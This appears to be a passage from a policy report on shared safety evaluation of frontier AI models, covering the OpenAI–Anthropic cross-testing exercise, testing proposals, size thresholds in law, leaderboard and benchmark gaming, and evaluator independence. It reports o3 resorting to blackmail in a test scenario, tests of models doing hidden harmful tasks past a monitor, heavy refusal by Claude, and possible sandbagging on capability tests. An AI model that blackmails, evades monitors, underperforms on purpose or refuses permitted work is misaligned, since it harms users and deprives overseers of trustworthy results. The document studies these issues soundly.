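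Sharing capabilities has a different effect from revealing who has them. In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published everything it learned, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Real open releases are delayed and incomplete, so they would achieve only part of this slowdown.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The best evidence that direct rivals can evaluate each other is an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. In June and early July 2025, each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their findings on 27 August.

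Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other limited but useful access. Each used the other's public API, which outside developers use to send requests to a model, and each relaxed some of its own external safety filters that would have blocked the tests. Neither shared unreleased models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both compared the results with those of their own models.

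*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. An AI auditor based on Claude did much of the work. It started from 250 written scenarios and held long conversations with each model, playing a user and inventing the setting. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. Anthropic also used hand-built scenarios designed to elicit harmful behavior, and tested whether the models could carry out a hidden harmful task without a monitor detecting it.

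OpenAI's tests covered whether the Claude models obeyed their instructions in the right order of priority, resisted attempts to get round their safeguards, made things up, or schemed against their users. The main findings were mixed for both companies:

| | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Did well | o3 and o4-mini were overall as well aligned as Claude or better | Claude was very good at keeping to its developer's instructions when a user tried to override them |
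| Did badly | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests | Claude was weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting tricks to bypass its safeguards |
| Other findings | o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs of one artificial scenario, and o4-mini in 1% | Claude declined to answer as many as 70% of questions in tests for made-up facts |

Anthropic reported that a competitor's model had done as well as its own, or better, when it could easily have chosen tests that made Claude look best. This is good evidence of honesty. But the models were already on sale, so neither company risked a delay, and OpenAI had launched the newer GPT-5 before the results came out. In terms of the worked example, d was very low. The exercise therefore shows that rivals will cooperate when they have little to lose by being honest, but it is weak evidence about what they would do with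 a valuable model a week before launch.

The comparisons were also rough, and both companies warned against making exact ones. Anthropic ran several tests with software built for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic could not see the OpenAI models' private reasoning or test o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time. Some of OpenAI's (2025) tests probably also favoured Claude, because they used attacks that people had found by probing OpenAI's models, and these might miss weaknesses specific to Claude.

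OpenAI and Anthropic also drew different conclusions about repeating their 2025 exercise. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and wanted more standardised tools for future rounds. Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organising and expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the test materials for anyone to use would be easier to scale. That would also suit smaller developers, which were not invited to the exercise and could not easily spare the staff.

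On 1 August, after the testing but before the publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. It said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that companies routinely test each other's systems to measure progress and improve safety. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

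The joint publication went ahead, so the two companies kept their commercial dispute out of the safety work. But a competitor can use the same access to look both for dangerous behaviour and for features worth matching, and the developer may be unable to tell which it is doing. A small developer that depends on a rival's model would be in a weaker position than OpenAI if the rival cut off its access.

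Both companies later negotiated a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models without keeping the other's data, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). The negotiations took place earlier in 2026, and it is unclear whether the companies completed the deal, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. The draft excluded unreleased models, as 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* reports. It would therefore not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

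### Musk's proposal for rivals to test one another

On 14 September 2026, Elon Musk told a summit in Los Angeles that competitors should test each other's models before release. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and his own company, xAI, along with "three or four" leading Chinese companies. Each would run automated tests on the others' models and raise the alarm if it found something worrying. Musk admitted that this might not be perfect but thought it much more likely to find problems than companies testing their own models. His rivals had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

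Competitors make good testers in some ways because they have the expertise and the computers, and they would enjoy finding a fault the developer missed. For the same reason, they might exaggerate what they found, particularly if an alarm could delay the release. They might also go easy on one another, since a company that tests a rival now will need that rival's approval later.

Musk's plan would also show competitors how capable an unreleased model is, which Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests keeping from them. A neutral evaluator could run rivals' tests and tell them only about serious dangers. This would keep most of the benefit of having competitors look for faults, and a smaller developer could contribute a good test without owning enough computers to run it. Altman has backed a different solution, Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, which also keeps rivals away from the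 model.

### Developers that stay outside

Meta is the most important company outside SAFA, but it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House Accord, which lets it choose its own auditor and does not require it to show its models to competitors. It seems willing to join shared commitments when d is low. If Zuckerberg is right that developers already have good reason to be careful, Meta would gain little from a common rule. S would then also be low for Meta, and trusting its rivals more would not change its decision.

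Companies that favour shared testing sometimes opt out of it. In September 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, the first time that had happened with a major model, according to Fladgate. Anthropic was calling for compulsory testing that same month. A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still skip a voluntary test that its competitors might also skip, but each time a company does so, the others have less reason to expect compliance.

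Chinese developers would have to give sensitive information to a body run by American competitors while the US government is trying to limit their access to chips. Their main private benefit would be easier sales abroad. Cooperation is more promising where it reveals little. A Chinese company could agree to a risk threshold, for example, without showing anyone its next model. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which drew on researchers from Chinese and American institutions, identifies work that rivals could share without giving up much competitive advantage, such as thresholds for unacceptable risk and ways to verify claims. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety.

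Developers of open-weight models lose little by disclosing a model they are about to publish anyway, but they could lose much more from a bad test result. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer update the safeguards or revoke anyone's access. A body that accepted this argument might reject an open model that it would have approved as a closed one. A certificate would also be less useful, since it could not cover versions that other people had altered. These developers could reasonably decline to join, however honest they thought the body was.

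Some of the smaller companies joined a pledge with broader sponsorship. In November 2026 the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral of France and Cohere, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, disclose their models' capabilities and risks, give early warning of danger, follow common technical standards and shut systems down when things go wrong. According to BetaKit, the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

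Gomez objected to Amodei's plan because of who would write the rules, and Cohere's signature is consistent with that objection. Governments took part in this agreement, and Cohere signed as an equal of OpenAI. But the call also required little of anyone at the start, since a promise of "some" testing lets a company decide how much to do. Google is helping to found SAFA, so its absence is not clear evidence against it. If the signatories go on to write detailed standards, membership will require more of them, and it will become clearer how many want to be tested.

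The Frontier Model Forum's history gives outsiders a further reason for caution. Its members set up a channel to warn one another about threats to their models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since used the Forum to counter distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Distillation is a safety concern because the copy may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. But it also lets competitors offer similar models more cheaply, so the three companies were protecting their sales as well, chiefly from Chinese developers.

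That does not make the cooperation improper, and a company is entitled to defend its work from copying. However, a Chinese or open-weight developer would have good reason to ask what else the same companies might do with its test results. SAFA could partly reassure such developers by barring its staff from passing members' information to any group that works on distillation, and by letting an outside auditor check that staff follow the rule.

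## Whether shared evaluations favour large developers

Complying with identical rules can take a much larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's, and critics find this part of the capture argument easiest to defend. A shared test can also favour the companies that get the most practice at it. The best evidence for this comes from Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath, which measure models' capabilities rather than their safety.

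### The cost of being tested

A developer pays some evaluation costs whatever the size of its model. It needs people who can design tests and interpret the results, a secure place to run dangerous tests, documents that explain its safety practices, and an auditor. Other costs grow with the model, such as the computing power for each run and the hours human testers spend attacking it. A more capable model also has more abilities worth checking.

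The fixed cost of building an evaluation can be much larger than the cost of running it, as with AISI's cyber range, Zero Energy. Twelve attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price of $168 a run would cost about $2,000. AISI spent five months building the range. Two engineers on $200,000 a year would have cost about $167,000 over that time, more than 80 times as much as the runs, and the real team was probably larger.

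Published estimates of what a test costs to make are scarce and rough. A commenter on the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* used job advertisements to estimate the cost of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. The estimate was $400,000 to $2 million. It assumed a project lead on $200,000 a year for seven months and payments of $300 to $1,000 for each of about 1,000 problems. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, for which the same method gives roughly $190,000 to $1.1 million.

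Someone also has to maintain each test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the institute found errors in 42% of the problems and released a new version in June 2026, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed.

The table gives an example with invented figures. Both developers need the same testing team, secure facility, paperwork and audit, which cost $5 million a year. Running the tests adds 0.5% of what each spends on training its models.

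| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $50 million | $10 billion |
| Spending on training | $20 million | $5 billion |
| Fixed costs of evaluation | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost of running the tests | $0.1 million | $25 million |
| Total | $5.1 million | $30 million |
| Share of annual budget | 10.2% | 0.3% |

The large developer pays almost six times as much as the small one, but the small one spends 34 times as large a share of its budget. In practice the gap in budget share would be somewhat narrower, because a large developer usually checks for more dangers and needs a bigger team.

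Free computing power would hardly help the small developer, since computing is only 2% of its bill. If a shared body supplied the team and the facility, leaving the developer to pay $1 million a year for paperwork and audits, the share taken up by the bill would fall to 2.2%. Felstead's proposal that developers pool computing power for safety work would therefore help small companies more if they could also share staff and test ranges.

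### Size thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with the unequal burden by exempting smaller developers. They measure size by the number of computing operations used to train a model, and sometimes also by the company's revenue.

| Law | Training computation | Company revenue | When the main duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | January 2026 |
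| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | January 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | No minimum | August 2025 |

Training the leading models takes roughly 10²⁷ operations, so the American states' thresholds are about a tenth of that and the EU's is about a hundredth.

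In California, anyone who has trained or started training a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. "Large" frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that the revenue test counts a company's affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large corporation is not exempt.

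The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion, so the fine, like the cost of testing, is the smallest burden for the largest companies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Illinois's law uses the same thresholds as California's but adds annual audits. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the Illinois law will probably cover only a handful of developers today, and perhaps more as computing gets cheaper and models grow.

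Exempting companies below a revenue threshold limits the burden on those that must pay for audits, but it works well only while audits are fairly cheap. An audit programme that costs $5 million takes at most 1% of the revenue of any company above the threshold. If audits came to cost $200 million a year, as Anthropic's contract with Accenture does, a company just over the threshold would spend 40% of its revenue on them.

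The EU relies more on judgement. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which obliges the developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is not that dangerous, and the European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Small companies are not exempt, but developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which lets smaller firms comply in simpler ways and ask the EU's AI Office for help with evaluations. This suits a small developer with a dangerous model better than the American approach does, because the developer still has to test the model but can get help. How much this helps depends on how many staff the AI Office can spare.

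### Dangerous models below the line

The main argument against these thresholds is that a model can be cheap and dangerous. Training methods improve, so a new model can match an older one with less computation. A developer can also distil a larger model and get much of its ability for a fraction of the price. New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models in a bill it passed in June 2025, which counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

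Modified models are harder to cover. California's count includes the computation used for later fine-tuning and modification, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. But removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes very little computation, and the person who does it may have no revenue. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training, which is far more than removing safeguards requires.

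A revenue threshold also leaves a gap. California's heavier duties would not apply to a company that has billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell yet, although it could easily afford to meet them.

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and want lawmakers to be ready to change both the number and the measure itself. The obvious replacement is a threshold based on what a model can do, as in Hassabis's plan, which would track the danger much more closely. But a developer would have to pay for tests to find out whether its model is capable enough to need testing, whereas it can work out its training computation from its own records. A shared body could avoid this problem by paying for a cheap screening test of every model above a fairly low level of computation, and requiring the full set of tests only for those that do well.

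### Chatbot Arena and the benefit of many attempts

Thresholds decide who takes a test, but the companies that take it may still not have equal chances. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this problem. Researchers at Cohere led the work, with co-authors from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions. Cohere makes open-weight models that compete with the ones the study says were favoured, and the study discloses that Cohere had entered its own models on the leaderboard. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted the paper.

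Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and chooses the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means users should prefer the stronger model in about 64% of comparisons. The method assumes that each score is a fair sample of what a model can do.

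Singh and colleagues examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested several anonymous versions of a model and published only the best result. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Meta tested 43 if the Arena's leaderboard for images is included. The start-up Reka tested one, and academic laboratories tested none.

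Because each score is partly luck, a developer that can choose the best of several versions' results tends to score higher than a developer with only one version, even if all the versions are equally good. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5σ above the mean, and the best of 27 about 2σ above it.

How many points this adds depends on σ, the spread in the versions' scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures imply values for σ of about 65 and 27, so they cannot come from the same assumptions. LMArena, which operates the Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests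 and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new users vote. A model with an 11-point lead would win only about 52% of comparisons.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of entering several versions of a model and keeping the best. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, without telling the Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error. The scores of the other pair were too. But this does not answer the complaint, because a developer that enters several versions and keeps the best can gain from differences within that margin. The experiment shows that luck can move a model several places, although two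 pairs are too few to show how much a typical developer gains.

LMArena's argument is stronger when the versions really differ. If a developer uses the Arena to find its best model and then releases that model, the higher score is deserved, at least as a measure of what Arena users like. But the developer still has an advantage over a competitor that could afford to build only one version. In one of the study's simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could choose among several entries.

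The two sides also disagree about whether the same rules applied to everyone. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy for a few preferred companies. LMArena says it published the policy in March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. If so, LMArena did not discriminate against Cohere. But a company that can build 27 versions of a model still benefits most from a policy that lets developers enter as many as they like.

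### Who gets the users' data

Every comparison also gives a developer data to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from many developers shared 29.7%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 68 times as much data as the leading academic and non-profit laboratories.

The Arena's rules gave some developers more data than others. Developers that entered more versions of their models saw more requests. The Arena also showed some companies' models far more often. OpenAI's and Google's models each reached 34% of the comparisons on a single day, while Reka's never exceeded 3.3%. A developer that hosted its own model could collect every request sent to it, while one that relied on another company for hosting could ask for only 20% of the data.

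LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. It also said that open models had 40.9% of the comparisons, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. Adding the study's own figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

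The data would be worth little if users' requests changed completely every month, but they do not. About 7% of the requests that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January. To see what a developer could gain, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of material, with different proportions from the Arena:

| Share of training material from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard, against a Llama model | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
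|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled while its general knowledge fell slightly, so it had got better at the test without getting better overall. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests taken from the Arena, with an AI model as the judge. LMArena therefore objects that the result does not show a gain on the Arena itself, where people vote. The objection is fair, and the real gain could be smaller, but ArenaHard scores track Arena rankings very closely, so some gain is likely.

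### What the Arena changed

Meta had meanwhile caused a separate dispute. The version of Llama 4 that did well on the Arena was experimental, and Meta had adjusted it to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena's operator as saying that Meta should have made this clearer and that its reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

Under the current rules, a developer that wants an unreleased model to have a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. The operator, now called Arena, removes the model if the released version differs from the tested one. It also marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version.

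The next table compares the study's five recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's later rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version, with no withdrawals | Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model, and they receive its results privately |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers can test several, subject to Arena's capacity |
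| Retire open and closed models at the same rate | No such rule |
| Choose comparisons to reduce uncertainty about scores | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Collecting fresh votes deals well with lucky scores, since luck in the first round does not carry over to the second. Arena has done much less about access to data. It still gives developers the conversations from their private tests, expressly to help them improve their models, so a company that tests more versions still learns more. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also listed new and leading models as examples of models Arena might show more often. The later version drops those examples but still lets Arena adjust how often models are shown.

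### FrontierMath and the sponsor's access

Anyone can see the votes that Chatbot Arena publishes, but FrontierMath's value depends on secrecy, because a model that has seen the answers can repeat them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines private evaluators as organisations that hide some or all of how they test models, and counts the Arena among them. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, fits the same definition, and outsiders have to trust its account of who else can see the hidden part of the benchmark.

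Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a mathematics test, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% of the problems, whereas earlier models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2%. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the test, as Fortune (2025) reported. In January a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

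OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

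The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not even to email one another about the problems. Many assumed that no AI company would see their work. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had barred the institute from naming OpenAI or revealing that it had access to the problems. Epoch AI later said it had told only some contributors that an AI company was paying, although it could have told all of them. The contract therefore does not explain why many contributors were not told about the company's involvement.

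Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, since outsiders could hardly check it and companies sometimes train on test material without noticing. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. It could run the test on dozens of small experimental models and keep whatever worked, while its competitors had to wait for Epoch AI to test their finished models.

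When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* cites the gap as a reason to examine such scores closely. There is little sign that OpenAI cheated, however. It may have used a more powerful set-up and more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* provides better evidence, from a later and harder set of problems. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems in use. Its GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two attempts, including five of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. It therefore solved 25% of the hidden problems and 11% of the visible ones, the opposite of what training on the answers would produce. However, the numbers are small, and the hidden problems may have been easier.

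Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access before they start, and its FrontierMath page now carries a notice about OpenAI. Withholding 50 solutions was a weaker remedy. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own and see the questions, and a company that has the questions can hire mathematicians to answer them.

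The institute went further in July 2026 with a new test made up of mathematical problems that nobody has solved, so there are no answers to leak. A program checks each proposed solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that the institute alone owns the test and that anyone can buy access to the checking programs. At launch, only OpenAI had bought access. Equal terms are an improvement on exclusive access, but a small developer may not be able to afford the price.

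### Who writes the tests

Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath could be unusual. A wider study by Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, asks who has influence over benchmarks in general. It used a public registry of 248 benchmarks and gave each one a weight

a = log(1 + c) + 0.25 × log(1 + s)

where c is the number of academic citations and s the number of "stars" from users of GitHub, a site for sharing code. The institutions that wrote a benchmark shared its weight equally, and each institution's influence was the sum of its shares.

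Influence was very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.89, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and a value close to 1 means one party has nearly everything. It was this unequal even though the formula uses logarithms, which shrink the lead of famous benchmarks. Among benchmarks with no stars, one with 10,000 citations counts only twice as much as one with 100. Three countries produced 83% of the benchmarks, while over the same years model development spread to more than 160 organisations by early 2025.

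The study does not show that large developers control the tests, since universities write many benchmarks and the study measures institutions' influence, not their motives. It also used an AI model to identify each author's employer, which will have introduced some errors. Cebrian and colleagues see benefits in the concentration too, since results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same few tests. In their simulation, adding new benchmarks faster reduced the concentration, while heavier penalties for over-fitting (tuning a model to a test) made little difference. A shared body that wanted to spread influence would therefore do better to pay outsiders to write new tests than to police how members prepare for existing ones.

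### From capability tests to safety tests

The Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath findings concern only capability evaluations. Cebrian and colleagues' registry also includes safety benchmarks, but their headline figures do not separate these from capability benchmarks. How far each result applies to a body like SAFA depends on what produced it.

Submitting many versions would help a developer in a shared safety evaluation almost as much as it does on Arena. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck. A developer that submits 10 versions, each with an independent chance, has a 65% chance that at least one passes, and with 27 versions the chance is 94%. The body could reduce this advantage by counting attempts and retesting the chosen version on new questions, much as Arena collects fresh votes.

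Banning withdrawals would be a worse idea for safety evaluations than for a leaderboard. An evaluation body wants developers to find faults in private tests and fix them, but if every failure became public, developers might avoid testing until they were sure of passing. The body could publish the number of failed attempts and keep the details private.

Privileged access to the questions would also matter, but its effect would depend on the test. A developer that knew the prompts in a safeguard test could train its model to refuse those and little else. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer may want a low score, because a high one brings delays and extra safeguards, so it might train the model to fail questions it could otherwise answer. Hassabis's held-out tests are meant to prevent this, but the developers would be paying for them, as OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. The body's contracts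 would have to state that funders get no access to the questions in return for their money, and that question writers can learn who the funders are.

The Arena's rules on how often a model appears and when it is retired matter much less in safety evaluation, because an evaluator can give every model the same number of attempts and does not need public votes. Unequal attention could work against large developers at first, since evaluators who spend more time on their models will find more faults. But those developers would also learn more about fixing them, while a small company whose model got a quick check might not hear of a fault until somebody exploited it.

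Meta's customised Llama 4 is perhaps the most worrying precedent. The model tested on the leaderboard differed from the released one, which misled some customers, and a similar difference in a safety test could leave the public with a model that nobody has checked. A written promise like the one Arena now requires would help at launch, but developers often update a model or its safeguards afterwards, so the body would also need a right to test the public version later without warning.

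## Whether evaluators that depend on developers can be believed

Most outside evaluators of frontier models depend on the developers in some way. An evaluator may hesitate to test a public model without warning if the results could embarrass a developer that decides whether it gets more work. Several evaluators have still published findings that reflect badly on a developer, so their work is useful. But dependence can make even an honest evaluator's report misleading, often without readers noticing.

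### How dependence bends an honest finding

An evaluator may need a developer's money, access to its models, its permission to publish and the prospect of future work.

An evaluator's financial dependence on a developer matters most when a result is ambiguous. Suppose a model deletes a log file during a test. It may have been hiding its actions or just freeing disk space, and another week of work would settle the question. An evaluator on a fixed fee, with a client in a hurry, could reasonably skip that work and record the result as inconclusive. Many small decisions like this will tend to favour the client, even if nobody lies.

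An evaluator's access determines which faults it can find. If it sees test results but not the engineers' messages about them, it will miss problems that the engineers noticed but never wrote a test for.

A developer that controls what an evaluator publishes can make an accurate report one-sided. Suppose the evaluator has six worrying pieces of evidence and four reassuring ones, and the worrying ones all describe training methods that competitors could copy. The developer has a legitimate reason to remove the worrying evidence, but the public then sees only the four reassuring pieces.

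A developer can choose among honest opinions by deciding which evaluators to rehire. Suppose five evaluators put the chance of a serious incident at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. If the developer keeps rehiring the most optimistic one, it will publish a figure of 2%, a third of the group's average, even though no evaluator has changed its estimate.

These effects weaken favourable reports much more than unfavourable ones. If 20 of 100 models had a serious fault, an evaluator that found 80% of faults and reported no false ones would give 16 models a bad report and 84 a clean one. Four of the 84 would be faulty, or about 5%. If narrow access or redactions kept half of the evaluator's findings from the public, only eight models would get a bad report, and 12 of the 92 with a clean report would be faulty, or 13%. Bad reports would still always be right, but a model with a clean report would be almost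 three times as likely to be faulty as before.

An evaluator that cannot learn enough about a model can also refuse to give a verdict. In February 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*.

### Who pays, and how much

Donations fund METR, which does not accept payment for evaluations. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, developers do give it access and free tokens, the units of text by which they measure and sell model use. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This ties METR to developers much less than a fee would, though it would presumably have to replace some of the tokens if a developer stopped supplying them.

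METR is far smaller than the companies it examines. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and conducting some 15 interviews.

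The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was smaller still. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit had two days at OpenAI at first, and eventually six. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. More time on site and more people would both have helped.

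Anthropic's agreement with Accenture would add many more people, but it would also involve a commercial relationship. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), so the money is not simply an audit fee. Anthropic's share is still nearly 60 times METR's 2024 grant.

Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic will nevertheless pay its evaluator, though it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI,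 so it has a general interest in their believing that AI is safe.

### METR inside Anthropic

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 are the most generous so far. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It fears details of the architecture could leak, since evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it will generally try to share them when an assessment requires them. An internal barrier also prevents METR staff on other Anthropic projects from seeing what METR's team learns, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

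METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that both sides defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

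Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. The middle tier offers less access but similar rights to publish. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval before they publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic will consider widening SecureBio's rights after it sees the review. Waiting for the review may be sensible caution with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to please the company.

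METR published two critical findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

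METR published the findings while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. An evaluator that wanted to please its host would be unlikely to have published them then, so they are good evidence of METR's independence.

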